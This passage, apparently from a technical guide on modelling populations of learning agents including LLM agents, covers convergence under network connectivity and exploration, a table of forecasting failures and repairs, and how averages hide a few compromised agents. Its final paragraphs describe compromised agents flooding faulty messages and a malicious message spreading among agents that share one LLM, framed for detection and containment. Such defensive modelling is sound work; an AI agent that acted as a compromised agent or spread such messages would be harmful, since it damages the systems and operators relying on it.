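Here δ is zero if one player's gain is always the other's loss, and grows as the two payoffs depart from that. ρ measures how connected the network is, and equals the number of contacts each agent has if that number is the same for all agents. With δ = 0.1, 200 agents in a ring are certain to settle if the exploration rate is above 0.2, while 200 fully connected agents need a rate above 19.9 to be certain. Learning may also settle below these values. In simulations by Leonte and colleagues, 200 agents on sparse random networks settled with little exploration.

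An operator can therefore stabilise a learning population by limiting each agent's contacts, or by making agents explore more, so that they choose worse actions more often. These results are for agents that follow a fixed learning formula. LLM agents that learn from notes in their prompts may behave differently, so the modeller should run them long enough to see whether they settle. If they don't, she can forecast a range of outcomes instead of a path. She should not estimate that range from a calm period, because Sanders and colleagues found that chaotic learning alternates between calm and volatile periods, as financial markets do.

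### Common symptoms and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Good one-step predictions but poor long forecasts | The dynamics stretch small differences | Forecast fewer steps, or a range of outcomes |
| Error stops falling as agents are added | Curved responses, misreadings shared within communities, or correlated copies of one LLM | Average over the misreadings, and track each community or model family |
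| Model fails on a new network | Agents respond to particular contacts | Group agents by number of contacts, or track linked pairs |
| Error rises after an LLM update | The agents' responses have changed | Measure the responses again and refit |
| Good fit to the past but wrong effect of a policy | Agents adapt, or the data lack such policies | Train on interventions, and wait for agents to adapt |
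| Same settings but different outcomes | Several stable states | Start from many states and estimate how often each outcome occurs |
| Population never settles | Agents keep learning from one another | Reduce contacts or increase exploration |

### What averages hide

A model that predicts an average well enough to pass all these tests can still miss the agents that do the most harm. Itkin notes that a single average is often enough to describe a population but misses its extremes.

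Suppose that 9,990 of 10,000 agents each send one faulty message a day, while ten compromised agents each send 5,000. The average is about 6 per agent, the same as in a population where every agent sends six, but the two populations need different remedies. In the first, shutting down the ten compromised agents would reduce the total by 83%, while shutting down ten agents at random would reduce it by about 0.1% on average.

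Random sampling is also a poor way to find such agents. A sample of 1,000 has a 35% chance of containing none of the ten, in which case the estimated average is 1 instead of 6. If it contains two, the estimate is 11. The operator would do better to search for warning signs, such as an unusual volume of messages, and to report the share of harm that comes from the worst 0.1% of agents alongside the average.

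A coarse-grained model can treat the compromised agents as a separate group, but ten agents are too few for chance to average out. One more or one fewer compromised agent changes the total harm by about 8%, so the modeller should simulate these agents individually and use the coarse-grained model for the rest. The modeller also needs to forecast how many agents will be compromised. If the weakness is in an LLM that many agents share, a single malicious message spreading among them could raise the number from ten to thousands.
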